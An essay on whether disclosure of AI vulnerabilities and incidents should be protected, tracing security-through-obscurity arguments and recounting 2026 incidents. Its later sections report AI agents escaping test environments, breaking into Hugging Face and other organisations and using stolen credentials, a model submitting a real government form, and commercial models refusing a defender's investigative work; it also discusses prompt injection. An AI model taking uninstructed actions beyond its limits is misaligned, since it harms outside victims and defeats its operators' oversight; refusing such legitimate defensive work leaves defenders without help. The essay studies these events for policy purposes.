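# Security through obscurity and AI incidents: should disclosure be protected or punished?

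## What "no security through obscurity" means

Security through obscurity means protecting a system by relying on attackers not knowing how it works or where it is weak. For example, a company might leave an administrator's page without a password because nobody outside knows the address. Cryptographers have argued against relying on this since the nineteenth century, and computer security engineers adopted the argument, usually as the slogan "no security through obscurity". Many engineers also apply the slogan to failures as well as designs, and think that anyone who finds a flaw or suffers a break-in should tell people about it.

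The slogan gained a new use in 2026, when AI agents entered computer systems without permission, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents are AI models that take actions through software tools, often over many steps without a person approving each one. The developers, which are the companies that build and train the models, had to decide whom to tell and when. Whether the slogan can guide them depends on what it requires, which is less than many people who quote it think.

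### The enemy has the machine

The principle began in military telegraphy. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set six conditions for a cipher that an army's commanders could use among themselves indefinitely. He became famous for the condition that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Under the other five, the cipher must be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically; it must suit the telegraph; one person must be able to carry and work it; it must be simple enough to use under strain; and correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it when they like.

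Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to the material part of the system, such as tables, codebooks and mechanical devices, and expressly excluded the key. He reasoned that an army that wants all its officers to send ciphered orders has to give the apparatus to many people, and even if all of them are loyal, the enemy may get a copy in any engagement. Copies can also be stolen. In Napoleon's Spanish war, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida. Kerckhoffs wanted the army to replace its codebook with a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

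In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon made this condition a working assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. He treated a cipher as a family of ways to scramble a message, with the key picking out one of them, and assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". Under this assumption, the eavesdropper knows every method in the family and how likely each key is. The intended reader also knows which key the sender chose.

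Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system. He replied that an eavesdropper unsure which of three types of cipher was used can treat the type as one more part of the key. This adds little to the eavesdropper's task, because three candidate types have at most three times as many keys as the largest type alone, while a simple scrambled alphabet already has 26! keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Shannon also defended the assumption that the enemy knows the system as pessimistic and therefore safe, and as realistic in the long run, because a user must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually. A large number of keys does not make a weak design secure, though. In Shannon's analysis, about 50 intercepted letters of English enciphered with a scrambled alphabet usually leave only one plausible message.

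Neither man asked for total openness. Systems that follow the principle still keep keys and passwords secret, but they confine the secrecy to something small that few people hold and that its owners can replace after a leak. By contrast, steganography, which hides the existence of a message, depends entirely on obscurity, as the textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* points out. For example, a letter in invisible ink is safe only until somebody checks for the ink.

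The principle allows an engineer to keep a sound design secret as an extra layer of protection. In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, a study of what AI researchers might learn from computer security, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede that hiding a well-built system may make it harder to attack, since the attacker must first work out how it functions. They do not ask anyone to reveal every detail, but they object to obscurity as the main protection because it breeds false confidence, and they add that decades of closed design have tended to leave systems weaker.

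### Three claims in one slogan

Applied to AI incidents, the slogan usually carries three claims at once:

- A design should not depend on secrecy for its safety.
- People who know of a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could use to make a system fail or misbehave, should make it known so that somebody repairs it.
- Organisations that have had an incident should disclose it so that others learn.

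Kerckhoffs and Shannon argued for the claim about design, that a system should be built as if the enemy knows how it works. A builder can fully accept this claim and still publish nothing. Shannon's own material first appeared in a confidential report in 1946, which the authorities later declassified.

The claim about vulnerabilities comes closer to following from the principle. Suppose a company knows of a hole in its software and leaves it open because no attacker seems to have noticed. The software is then safe only because attackers don't know about the hole, which is what Kerckhoffs warned against. This implies that the company should close the hole. To conclude that it should also tell people, we must also assume that attackers are likely to find the hole anyway, that a repair or some other protection exists, and that the people who can apply it will hear of it and act before attackers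 do.

Hall and colleagues argue for the first of these additions. They say the vulnerability is the flaw, whichever attack exposed it, so hiding the flaw does not stop a malicious person from finding it. The rest is largely about timing. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything immediately, and attackers may exploit the flaw before a repair exists. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the product's maker first and publishes after a fixed time or a repair. Most security researchers favour some staged process that ends in publication. The case for publishing is much weaker where no repair is possible, because attackers may gain more from the news than defenders.

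Kerckhoffs went beyond his own condition. He published a way to break the most common ciphers of one widely trusted type, and wrote that he did not think he was a bad citizen for exposing a situation that foreign enemies could exploit all too easily. His argument was about vulnerabilities and rested on a judgement about what the enemy could already do.

The claim about incidents is further still from the original principle. A company that conceals an incident is often hiding it from customers, regulators and courts, and whether attackers know about it may make no difference. Calling this concealment "obscurity" is an analogy, so the argument for disclosure needs its own premises: that other developers run systems similar enough to fail in the same way, that the account is detailed enough to learn from, and that its readers will change what they do. It also needs a premise about how companies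 will respond. If a company knows that disclosing any incident it finds will seriously damage it, it may search less thoroughly or write less down, and a demand for openness could then leave everybody knowing less. Kerckhoffs's principle can't be used to determine how large that effect is.

### Agents, test environments and incidents

Developers train agents on practice tasks and evaluate them on test tasks. Both usually happen in a test environment, a computer set-up that imitates real systems and is supposed to keep the agent away from them. Vulnerabilities can be in the model, which may follow instructions it should ignore; in the test environment, where a wrong network setting may give the agent access to the internet; or in an outside company's software that the agent reaches through that access.

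An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit its operator had set. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, as when an agent tries to contact a forbidden address and a network filter stops it. Near misses matter for learning because they reveal weaknesses with little or no harm to outsiders. They are also the easiest events to keep secret, because people outside the company see no effects.

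In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA) issued voluntary guidance for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The guidance provides official terms for part of this subject. It uses "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" because, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains, a recent executive order has federal agencies make that change.

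*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep it under human oversight. Actions are "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take them. The event counts even if it affects no one outside. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

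The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from the older idea of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's server on its own initiative. But an agent that makes unauthorised payments or moves machinery without permission causes a control incident even if no computer's security is compromised.

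A case at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows the difference. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the company asked a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. Nobody had hacked the model or told it to use the real site.

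The definition leaves out many events. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text that an agent reads and mistakes for an order. The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so they do not count them as the primary cause of a control incident, although the harm to a victim may be identical. These actions still fall within broader senses of "incident", such as the one NIST itself used in its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. A law that protected only reports of control incidents would therefore not cover many events that people would want to hear about.

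Kerckhoffs's condition applies directly to the design of test environments. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to build their controls in the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. The agent takes the place of the enemy Kerckhoffs had in mind in 1883, so a barrier that holds only while the agent fails to notice a gap is a poor one. Disclosure is a separate and complicated matter, because an honest account of an incident may reveal a vulnerability. If an agent entered a company's server through a previously unknown flaw, publishing a full account before the flaw was repaired would show everyone else how to get in.

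### Telling the victim, the authorities and the public

Disclosure covers three acts with different audiences. Notifying means telling the people or organisations affected, reporting means telling an authority or another designated body, and publishing means telling everyone. Suppose a developer tests an agent on a practice copy of a clinic's appointment system, but a wrong setting lets the agent reach a real clinic's system and move eleven appointments. The developer notifies the clinic by phone that afternoon and lists the changes so that the staff can undo them. A few days later, it reports the incident to a government office in a confidential account that includes the agent's logs and the faulty setting. After a month, it publishes a description on its website without naming the clinic.

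The developer could have done any one of these without the others. The clinic needs the details of its own calendar quickly, whether or not anyone else learns from the event. The government office wants to know the causes so it can compare them with causes elsewhere. The public wants enough information to judge whether the developer is trustworthy, and other developers want enough to check their own settings. A person can reasonably favour immediate notification, confidential reporting and delayed publication of the same incident.

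Official documents make similar distinctions in different terms. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a May 2026 workshop, uses "incident reporting" to mean a formal notification to a designated government body and "information sharing" to mean a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. The October guidance also has separate practices for dealing with affected parties, government and the public.

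The developer is rarely the only party that can disclose an incident. An employee may have read the logs. An outside researcher may have found the vulnerability before any agent used it. A government tester may see the agent cross a limit while examining a model. A victim may spot the intrusion in its own records, even if it has nothing to do with building AI. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga observes that none of the organisations hit in 2026 was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

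Each of them risks something different by speaking. For a developer, the main danger is what others do with the information. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, and Hoefer notes that these facts could be as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The developer may face fines, lawsuits and investigations, and customers may leave before any of these begin. A victim that goes public may also lose customers, and may have to explain its own defences. An employee or a government tester can be dismissed for breaking a duty of confidence. Researchers who reported security flaws in earlier decades sometimes met with hostility, and Hall and colleagues find that those who study AI systems remain at risk because company policies are uncertain and inconsistent.

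"Punishing disclosure" can therefore mean punishing someone for speaking, as when an employer dismisses an engineer who reports a problem, or punishing the conduct disclosed, as when a court fines a developer for careless testing on the evidence of the developer's own report. Even if the fine is deserved, it may discourage other developers from reporting. A law can also encourage disclosure by fining companies that fail to disclose.

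Lawmakers who want to protect disclosure have two main tools. A safe harbour spares those who disclose from specified penalties if they meet stated conditions, such as disclosing promptly and repairing the damage. A use ban is narrower. Nobody may use the report as evidence against the party that made it, but an authority that proves the same facts from other sources can still impose a penalty. Either tool could cover reporting but not publishing, or researchers but not developers. The question is which penalties a person or company should escape by disclosing an AI vulnerability or incident, and on what conditions. The answer will also influence how hard developers look for incidents and how much care they take to prevent them.

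## When openness helps defenders and when it helps attackers

Protecting disclosures that mostly help attackers makes little sense. When a company publishes a vulnerability, or an account of an incident that reveals one, it informs both the people who could repair the flaw and those who could exploit it. Security researchers argued in the early 2000s about which group gains more. Their answers depend largely on how fast defenders can repair a flaw and how likely attackers are to find it without help, and AI agents change both.

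### A hidden pit works once

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security in the Clinton White House, asked why competent people held opposite views about secrecy. Programmers said there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers said loose lips sink ships. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft of the model he published in 2004, explains the disagreement using the example of a pit that a householder has dug in a path and covered with leaves. The first trespasser falls in. If he survives, he will avoid the pit next time, and so will any friends he tells about it.

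In Swire's model, a secret protects less when attackers can try more often, learn more from each attempt and tell each other more. He imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of them trapped. An attacker with a single try has a one in twelve chance of picking the untrapped one. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts in a month, about the number Swire says the US military's computers faced. If they learn nothing from one another, roughly 833 attempts succeed, and the traps stop more than 90%. If every attacker knows how the earlier attempts ended, somebody finds the untrapped way in by the twelfth attempt at the latest, so the traps stop at most eleven attempts, or about 0.1%.

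A defender can regain some of the lost protection by moving the traps between attacks. Keys and passwords have a similar effect because an attacker who steals one person's key still has to start again with the next person. This is why Kerckhoffs could let the enemy have the machine and still rely on a secret key. Swire also makes an exception for surveillance. A burglar who falls into a pit knows where it is, but a burglar filmed by a hidden camera may learn nothing, so the camera can stay useful through many break-ins if its owner keeps it secret.

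The finished 2004 article added the defenders' side. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four combinations. Advocates of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, assume that disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers hardly at all. Military planners assume that it helps attackers a lot and defenders hardly at all, because an army can warn its own units and order them to act. Disclosure may also help both sides, which Swire calls the information-sharing case, or neither, when everybody already knows the facts. He concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when many outsiders use the system and nobody can reach only the friendly ones or order them to repair it.

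The model has no numbers in it, and its most important quantity, how much attackers learn from each attempt, is hard to observe. Shostack argued in *Swire on Disclosure* that defenders will struggle to estimate it and will make bad decisions if they guess too low, for instance by assuming that an attacker needs weeks to work something out. Swire agreed in a reply that the estimate is often hard. He was less willing to accept Aitel's (2004) claim, in the mailing-list thread *Security & Obscurity*, that anyone can run a program as many times as an attack requires. Swire answered that an attacker may not have continuous access to a program on somebody else's computer.

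An AI agent can be either the target of an attack or the attacker. An outsider who attacks an agent on a developer's servers has only the access the developer allows, and the developer can watch for repeated attempts and close the account. An agent trying to get past a barrier in a test environment is in a much better position, because the developer may run it thousands of times. Separate runs may share no memory, but if training rewards a run that got past a barrier, later versions of the model become more likely to do the same. Swire's attackers had to tell each other about the pit, but these agents don't need to communicate. Whatever it tells outsiders, a developer should therefore not count on a gap staying hidden from its own agent.

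### Why openness might help both sides equally

Swire's two questions don't settle whether openness helps attackers or defenders more. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under standard assumptions about software testing, it helps both equally. By an "open" system he meant one where vulnerabilities are easier to find, usually because outsiders can read the code.

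Suppose a program has many bugs, and that bug *i* survives *t* hours of random testing with probability e^(−Eᵢt), where Eᵢ is larger for bugs that are easier to find. If testers remove each bug as they find it, the program's failure rate after *t* hours is about K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code. Ten times as much testing therefore cuts the failure rate to about a tenth.

If closing the system makes every bug take λ times as long to find, attackers slow down by a factor of λ. But testers slow down too, so their *t* hours remove only as many bugs as *t*/λ hours would in an open system. The attackers' rate of success is therefore (1/λ) × K/(*t*/λ) = K/*t*, the same as in the open system.

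For example, suppose 10,000 hours of open testing produces a program that an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to break. Let λ be 5, the top of the range that Anderson cites for mature software in a later version of the argument, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. In the closed system, 10,000 hours of testing achieves only as much as 2,000 hours of open testing, so an attacker who could read the code would break the program in about 2,000 hours. But the attacker can't read the code either, so the attack takes five times as long, or about 10,000 hours.

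Anderson thought a company would gain little by showing a large commercial product's code only to its own testers, because a few dozen paid testers do much less testing than the tens of thousands of outsiders who try the product before its final release. This argument does not apply well to a developer's test environment. No outsiders use the environment, so the developer loses little free testing by keeping it secret, but the developer also has to find nearly all the faults itself.

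The result holds only if there are many independent bugs, which people find at random and fix immediately. Anderson did not think the real world was like this. He presented the theorem as a way to find out which departures from these conditions matter, and several matter for disclosure.

Slow repair is probably the most important reason the equality fails. One study of IBM mainframes found that the company fixed operating system bugs the eighth time customers reported them. Customers also have reason to delay installing a repair, because it may break a working system. Anderson observed that most network attacks used published vulnerabilities for which a repair was already available. If attackers read about a vulnerability today and defenders install the repair three months later, the equality fails for those three months, even if it holds in the long run. Hall and colleagues cite a similar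 caution from the security writer Bruce Schneier, that open code improves security only if people study it and its developers fix bugs promptly.

Bugs may also be related, so that news of one leads people to others. For about 20 years banks used special processors to protect the PINs of cash machines, and few people outside the payment industry paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed, and Anderson judged that these attacks had left the technology largely ineffective. Supporters of secrecy can call this a success because the processors went about two decades without a published attack, while critics can call it a failure because secrecy let the banks go on buying a weak design. Which reading is right depends on whether anyone was quietly exploiting the processors in the meantime, which outsiders could not know.

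Finally, an attacker needs only one bug. Anderson gives the extreme example of a program with a million bugs, each so rare that a tester would need a billion hours on average to find it. An attacker can expect to find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours has only about a one in a thousand chance of having found that bug first.

### Does finding flaws do any good?

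If attackers are unlikely to find the particular bug that a researcher has found, as with Anderson's million rare bugs, disclosing it may cause attacks that would otherwise never have happened. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla worked out when this is so.

Take a researcher who is the first person to discover a vulnerability in widely used software. If she tells the maker, the maker releases a repair and an announcement together. Attackers then learn about the flaw and go after the machines whose owners have not yet installed the repair. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If she says nothing, there may never be an attack. But there is some probability *p* that an attacker finds the flaw independently, exploits it in private at a cost of C_priv, and is eventually noticed, after which the public attacks follow as before. Telling the maker reduces the expected cost of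 attacks only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

*p* has to be above 50% if private attacks would do as much damage as public ones, and above 80% if they would do a quarter as much. Rescorla expected attacks to be less frequent in the private phase than at the public peak, because fewer attackers know about the flaw, and he cited estimates that such secrets leak after about a month. His assumptions favored disclosure in other ways. For instance, he assumed that anyone who rediscovers the flaw is an attacker, though it could just as easily be another honest researcher.

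The answer then depends on *p*. Rescorla could not rule out from his data that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a given program at a constant rate for years. If they do, the supply is practically endless and any particular flaw is unlikely to be found twice. When a critic on a mailing list objected that others very often found the same bugs he did, Rescorla replied that the extent of independent rediscovery was an open question that needed more study. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) examined that question. A later analysis with more data found that the supply of vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system, did decline over time, though later and more slowly than Ozment had first predicted. This is evidence against an endless supply, at least for OpenBSD, but the decline was slow enough that Rescorla's doubt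 could still be well founded.

The evidence is better that immediate publication helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study, compared attacks on vulnerabilities that finders had disclosed to everyone with attacks on those they had disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population, and it raised the risk that they would start soon after the disclosure. These results support limiting early disclosure, but they don't show that silence would be better still, because both groups of vulnerabilities had been disclosed to someone.

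Rescorla's case for silence looks weaker when an AI agent has exploited the flaw. His researcher has her own habits of searching, so others may never find the flaw she found. A widely used model runs in many copies that search in much the same way, so if one copy finds a flaw during an unrelated task, other copies are likely to find it too. This raises *p*, the chance of rediscovery. The agent has also already used the flaw, so somebody may have suffered a loss and may need to know how it happened. However, I know of no measurement of *p* for agents, so the argument that similar copies will find the same flaws is plausible but unproven.

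### Coordinated disclosure as a compromise

Most security researchers settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw warns the maker privately and publishes later. The maker uses the private period to write and test a fix. If the agreed time runs out without one, the finder may publish anyway.

The private period makes sense because knowledge of an attack often spreads surprisingly slowly among attackers, as network security experts told Swire in interviews. Many attackers only followed a script that somebody else had written, and if a step failed they did not know why. The maker therefore often had time to prepare a repair before it said anything in public.

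The public announcement at the end makes sense because a repair has to reach everyone who uses the software. Swire argues that if Microsoft tried to tell only its authorised service staff about a flaw in its email program, thousands or even millions of people would have to know, and attackers would soon be among them. The company would spend a great deal on secrecy and get little for it. Hall and colleagues add that other designers learn from a published flaw what not to build. They also report that researchers expect anyone who publishes an attack to offer some further insight, such as a defence against it.

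The deadline exists because makers otherwise tend to wait. Anderson had long dealt with companies that kept quiet about bugs and shipped fixes only when forced to, for example by television publicity. Some feared that a fix would undermine their earlier claims of complete protection. Even a deadline did not always work. His team once gave a company nine months, and its departments spent all of it arguing about which of them was to blame. Other companies told their customers that attacks his team had published were "not important", so the customers did nothing.

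Companies have also tried to stop publication through the courts. In February 2003 Citibank sought a court order to stop the disclosure of flaws in cash-machine systems. Anderson and two colleagues had described the flaws while serving as expert witnesses at a trial. They published their technical report in the days before the hearing, and readers downloaded it more than 110,000 times. Legal protection for outside researchers would improve their chances in such disputes.

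Economists and engineers still disagreed about how long the private period should be. In Anderson's summary of the debate, Rescorla wanted longer delays, while Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu argued in 2004 that either disclosure should come sooner or makers should bear more liability for their flaws. Both early disclosure and greater liability give makers a reason to fix flaws quickly, so on this view a government that relaxes one may need to tighten the other. Hall and colleagues write that the right length depends on the context and that people in the field are still discussing it.

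A government office that receives confidential reports would not necessarily be neutral. Anderson wrote that the US government preferred to hear about vulnerabilities in some products first, so that police and intelligence agencies could exploit them for a while before the maker fixed them.

### When no repair is coming

Coordinated disclosure assumes that someone can repair the flaw if given time before publication. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that it is therefore a poor guide for some AI research, since publication favours attackers more where repairs are hard. Swire had noticed the same problem in cryptography. At times the best codebreakers could read anything the best codemakers wrote, and an army that announced a weakness in its cipher then would have helped the enemy without getting a better cipher in return.

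AI incidents involve both kinds of flaw, often in the same event. Three examples show how much the audience for the news can vary.

| Weakness | Who can act on the news | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in ordinary software that an agent exploited | The software's maker writes a repair, and its users install it | Days for some users, months for others |
| A prompt injection weakness in an agent | Companies and people who use the agent limit what it can read and do; its developer makes attacks harder | Limits can take effect the same day; nobody has a date for a full repair |
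| A faulty test environment | The developer that runs it, and other developers with a similar set-up | Usually as soon as they know what to look for |

The software bug fits coordinated disclosure well, even though an agent found it rather than a researcher. The agent's developer takes the researcher's place and reports the bug to the software's maker. The developer should do this quickly, since one intruder has already got in through the bug.

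The faulty test environment is easier still to disclose safely. Its developer owns it and can correct a wrong network setting without waiting for millions of customers to install a patch. After the correction, a description of the mistake is of little use to outside attackers, but it may help other developers find the same mistake in their own set-ups. The developer can therefore publish early, unless the fault lies in testing software that other developers also use. In that case, those developers need a private warning first.

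Prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes planted text for an order, is the hard case. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, Michael Bargury argues against asking researchers to report each successful prompt privately to the company. He says that blocking one prompt doesn't fix the weakness, because another will surface, often the same day, and that calling it "fixed" only makes users less careful. In his account, making an agent more powerful also makes it riskier, because an attacker who takes control of it can make it do anything it can do for its user, so users who live with that risk deserve to see what can go wrong.

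Bargury proposes treating these prompts like malware. When security teams find a new virus, they publish its hash (a short fingerprint of the file) as soon as they can, so that other teams can recognise it. They don't tell Microsoft privately and wait for a fix to Windows. He reserves private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture that its maker can correct.

Bargury concludes that people should publish the flaw because it can't be fixed, while Shevlane and Dafoe's argument supports keeping such a flaw secret. The disagreement is mostly about who the defenders are. If only the developer can defend against attacks, publishing doesn't help until the developer has a fix. But a company that uses an agent to answer email can immediately remove the agent's ability to send money if it knows about the danger. Bargury is right about these defenders, and there are many of them.

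His comparison with malware is less convincing for the prompts themselves. A fingerprint helps defenders recognise a virus without giving attackers a copy. A prompt's fingerprint would stop matching after someone changed a word, and publishing the full text would give attackers something to use. The company with the email agent only needs to know which product is affected, what access the agent had and what the attacker got it to do. A researcher can demonstrate all this in public without revealing the prompt's wording. Other researchers can't easily check the claim without the prompt, so they should be able to get it on request.

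Claims about security flaws in AI systems are often hard to check. *Mind the Gap*, a position paper by Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues with data from June 2025, argues that existing disclosure methods are bound to fail for AI security. The main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, started in 1999, mostly covers software that people can inspect. AI developers usually keep their models and training data confidential, so outsiders often can't reproduce a reported weakness, and the developer may be unable to prove it exists without revealing something valuable.

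Bieringer and colleagues also point out that weaknesses in AI are often not specific to one model. The same kind of attack may work against any model that takes similar input. This makes coordinated disclosure impractical, because the finder no longer knows whom to tell. If an agent runs on one company's model, uses another company's browser and works for a third company, each can say that another is responsible for the weakness. The finder could tell all three and all their competitors, but that is close to publishing the weakness.

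Catalogues of AI incidents do not fill the gap. Bieringer and colleagues examined a draft standard with 29 fields for describing harmful AI events and found none about the attacker or the weakness that the attacker used. An engineer could not learn from such a catalogue what to repair, though a regulator could learn how many people were hurt. Of the nine databases they compared, five relied on published material such as research papers and news reports, three took direct submissions and one used anonymous reports. "Doomed to fail" seems too strong a verdict, because the missing fields can be added, and Bieringer and colleagues accept that some of the shortcomings are easy to address. The confidentiality of models and the question of who owns a shared weakness are more serious problems, and they propose an independent body to deal with them.

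### Which facts can go out at once

Few of the facts in an account of an incident help an attacker. Suppose an agent leaves its test environment through a wrong network setting and enters another company's server through an unknown bug in that server's software. The developer can immediately say that this happened, when it happened, that a wrong setting was the cause, what task the agent had, how long it went unnoticed and what it changed on the server. This information wouldn't let an attacker break into anything, and it is most of what the public needs to judge the developer.

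Other facts should be published only after a particular event. The exact setting can be published once the developer has corrected it, and the bug once the software's maker has released a fix or missed the deadline for one. The company that owns the server needs every detail immediately, but its name should stay private until it has fixed the vulnerability, because attackers might otherwise try to get in the same way.

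A small remainder may have to stay secret much longer. It includes the wording of prompts that still work, passwords and keys that their owners have not yet replaced, and details of how the developer monitors its agents, which are kept secret for the same reason that Swire's householder does not say where the camera is. A developer can disclose that its monitoring missed something for three days without explaining how to get past it.

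Dividing an account in this way assumes a real difference between describing a flaw and showing how to exploit it. Rescorla cites an earlier study which found that attacks were relatively rare when only a description was public and rose dramatically once somebody released a tool. The total grew roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure, doubling when the time quadrupled. But these were human attackers, many of whom got stuck at step 23. US agencies now tell developers to expect agents that frequently find and exploit vulnerabilities, and such an agent may be able to turn a description into a working attack by itself. Developers can probably publish less technical detail safely before a repair than they could in 2004, and the case for a quick repair is stronger.

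It also matters who decides that a fact is dangerous. Swire expected companies with market power, and government agencies, to keep more secret than is good for everyone else. When an antitrust settlement required Microsoft to share information about its software but let it withhold anything that might harm security, Anderson remarked that the company was finding many more aspects of its systems relevant to security than anyone had thought. A developer with an embarrassing incident is similarly tempted to cite security as a reason for secrecy. Any rule that lets it delay publication for security reasons should require it to name the unrepaired flaw, at least in confidence, and set a date on which the delay ends.

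## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 became known

Nearly everything outsiders know about the agent incidents of 2026 comes from the organisations involved. Hugging Face detected and announced an intrusion before anyone knew that the intruders were OpenAI's agents. Anthropic found three break-ins by searching its old test records. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, a security alarm went off during a test.

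Press accounts differ on how long each organisation waited, because they start counting from different events. The dates in this table come from the organisations' own reports, except the date of AISI's announcement, which comes from Cyber Daily.

| Incident | When it happened | When the organisation running the agents knew | When it told those affected | When the public heard | Who revealed it |
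|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alarm on 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July, after Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents use four accounts on other services during the same attack | From 9 July | One account by 20 July; all four by 28 July | Notices under way by 28 July | 28 July | OpenAI |
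| OpenAI agents in training use access tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed | 13 and 26 May | A team saw forbidden internet access around 26 May | No date given | By 26 August | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | Notices on 27 July; two of the three reached by 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Agents under test at AISI target people and organisations online | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub before the announcement; others on unstated dates | 4 August | AISI |

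Most of the delay in disclosure came before the companies understood what their agents had done. The earliest break-in by Anthropic's agents went unnoticed for about three months, but its staff sent notices within three days of finding it and published within six. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and told the public the next day. An earlier search might have made much more difference than a legal deadline counted from the day of discovery, which would have changed little in either case.

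The date of discovery is also hard to establish. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports a gap of five days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts from the signs that OpenAI missed. The earliest sign that OpenAI has acknowledged came eight weeks before its announcement, and before the break-in at Hugging Face. These figures are compatible because OpenAI disclosed the break-in quickly once it knew about it, but was slow to recognise that its agents were out of control.

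### How two companies found they had the same incident

Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July and publicly disclosed the intrusion three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had entered part of the company's production systems through a malicious dataset and had reached some internal data and several credentials. Hugging Face closed the flaws before describing them. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data, and it advised users to replace their access tokens (which work like passwords) as a precaution. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

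The company did not know who was running the agents or which model they used. It wanted to use AI models to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender submitting attack code from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, and advised other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it.

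On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later an alarm at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials in its research systems, but at first nobody connected this to the intrusion at Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Hugging Face added that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

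OpenAI would probably have called about the credentials even if Hugging Face had published nothing. But if Hugging Face had not investigated, it would have had nothing to compare the credentials with, and OpenAI might have reported only a few stolen passwords. Hugging Face's records were as important as OpenAI's in identifying the source.

Hugging Face already had an OpenAI server's name in its records and the police had a report, so OpenAI might not have been able to keep its part in the incident secret for long. Its prompt announcement is therefore weak evidence of whether a developer would disclose an incident that nobody else could discover.

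Anthropic's case is better evidence. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins, and apparently nobody was about to expose them. Anthropic published even though it could probably have kept quiet, at least for a while.

### What OpenAI added in five weeks

In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model". It had been testing both models, with some of their usual safeguards turned off, on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can break into software. It called these findings preliminary. It also said the agents had got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. It did not name the software, whose maker was still working on a fix.

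Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner, head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who wanted OpenAI to publish far more "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it".

On 28 July OpenAI identified the software as Artifactory, made by the company JFrog, which stores software packages and passes them on to other programs. OpenAI also said that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, and that the "pre-release model" was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Readers of the first announcement could have thought the model was about to go on sale.

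Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes don't show that public reporting failed, because a dated correction preserves what a company knew and when. Changing the text silently would be the failure. This seems right, and it matters for any rule that penalises inaccurate disclosures. If OpenAI had waited until it was sure of everything, it would have published nothing until late August.

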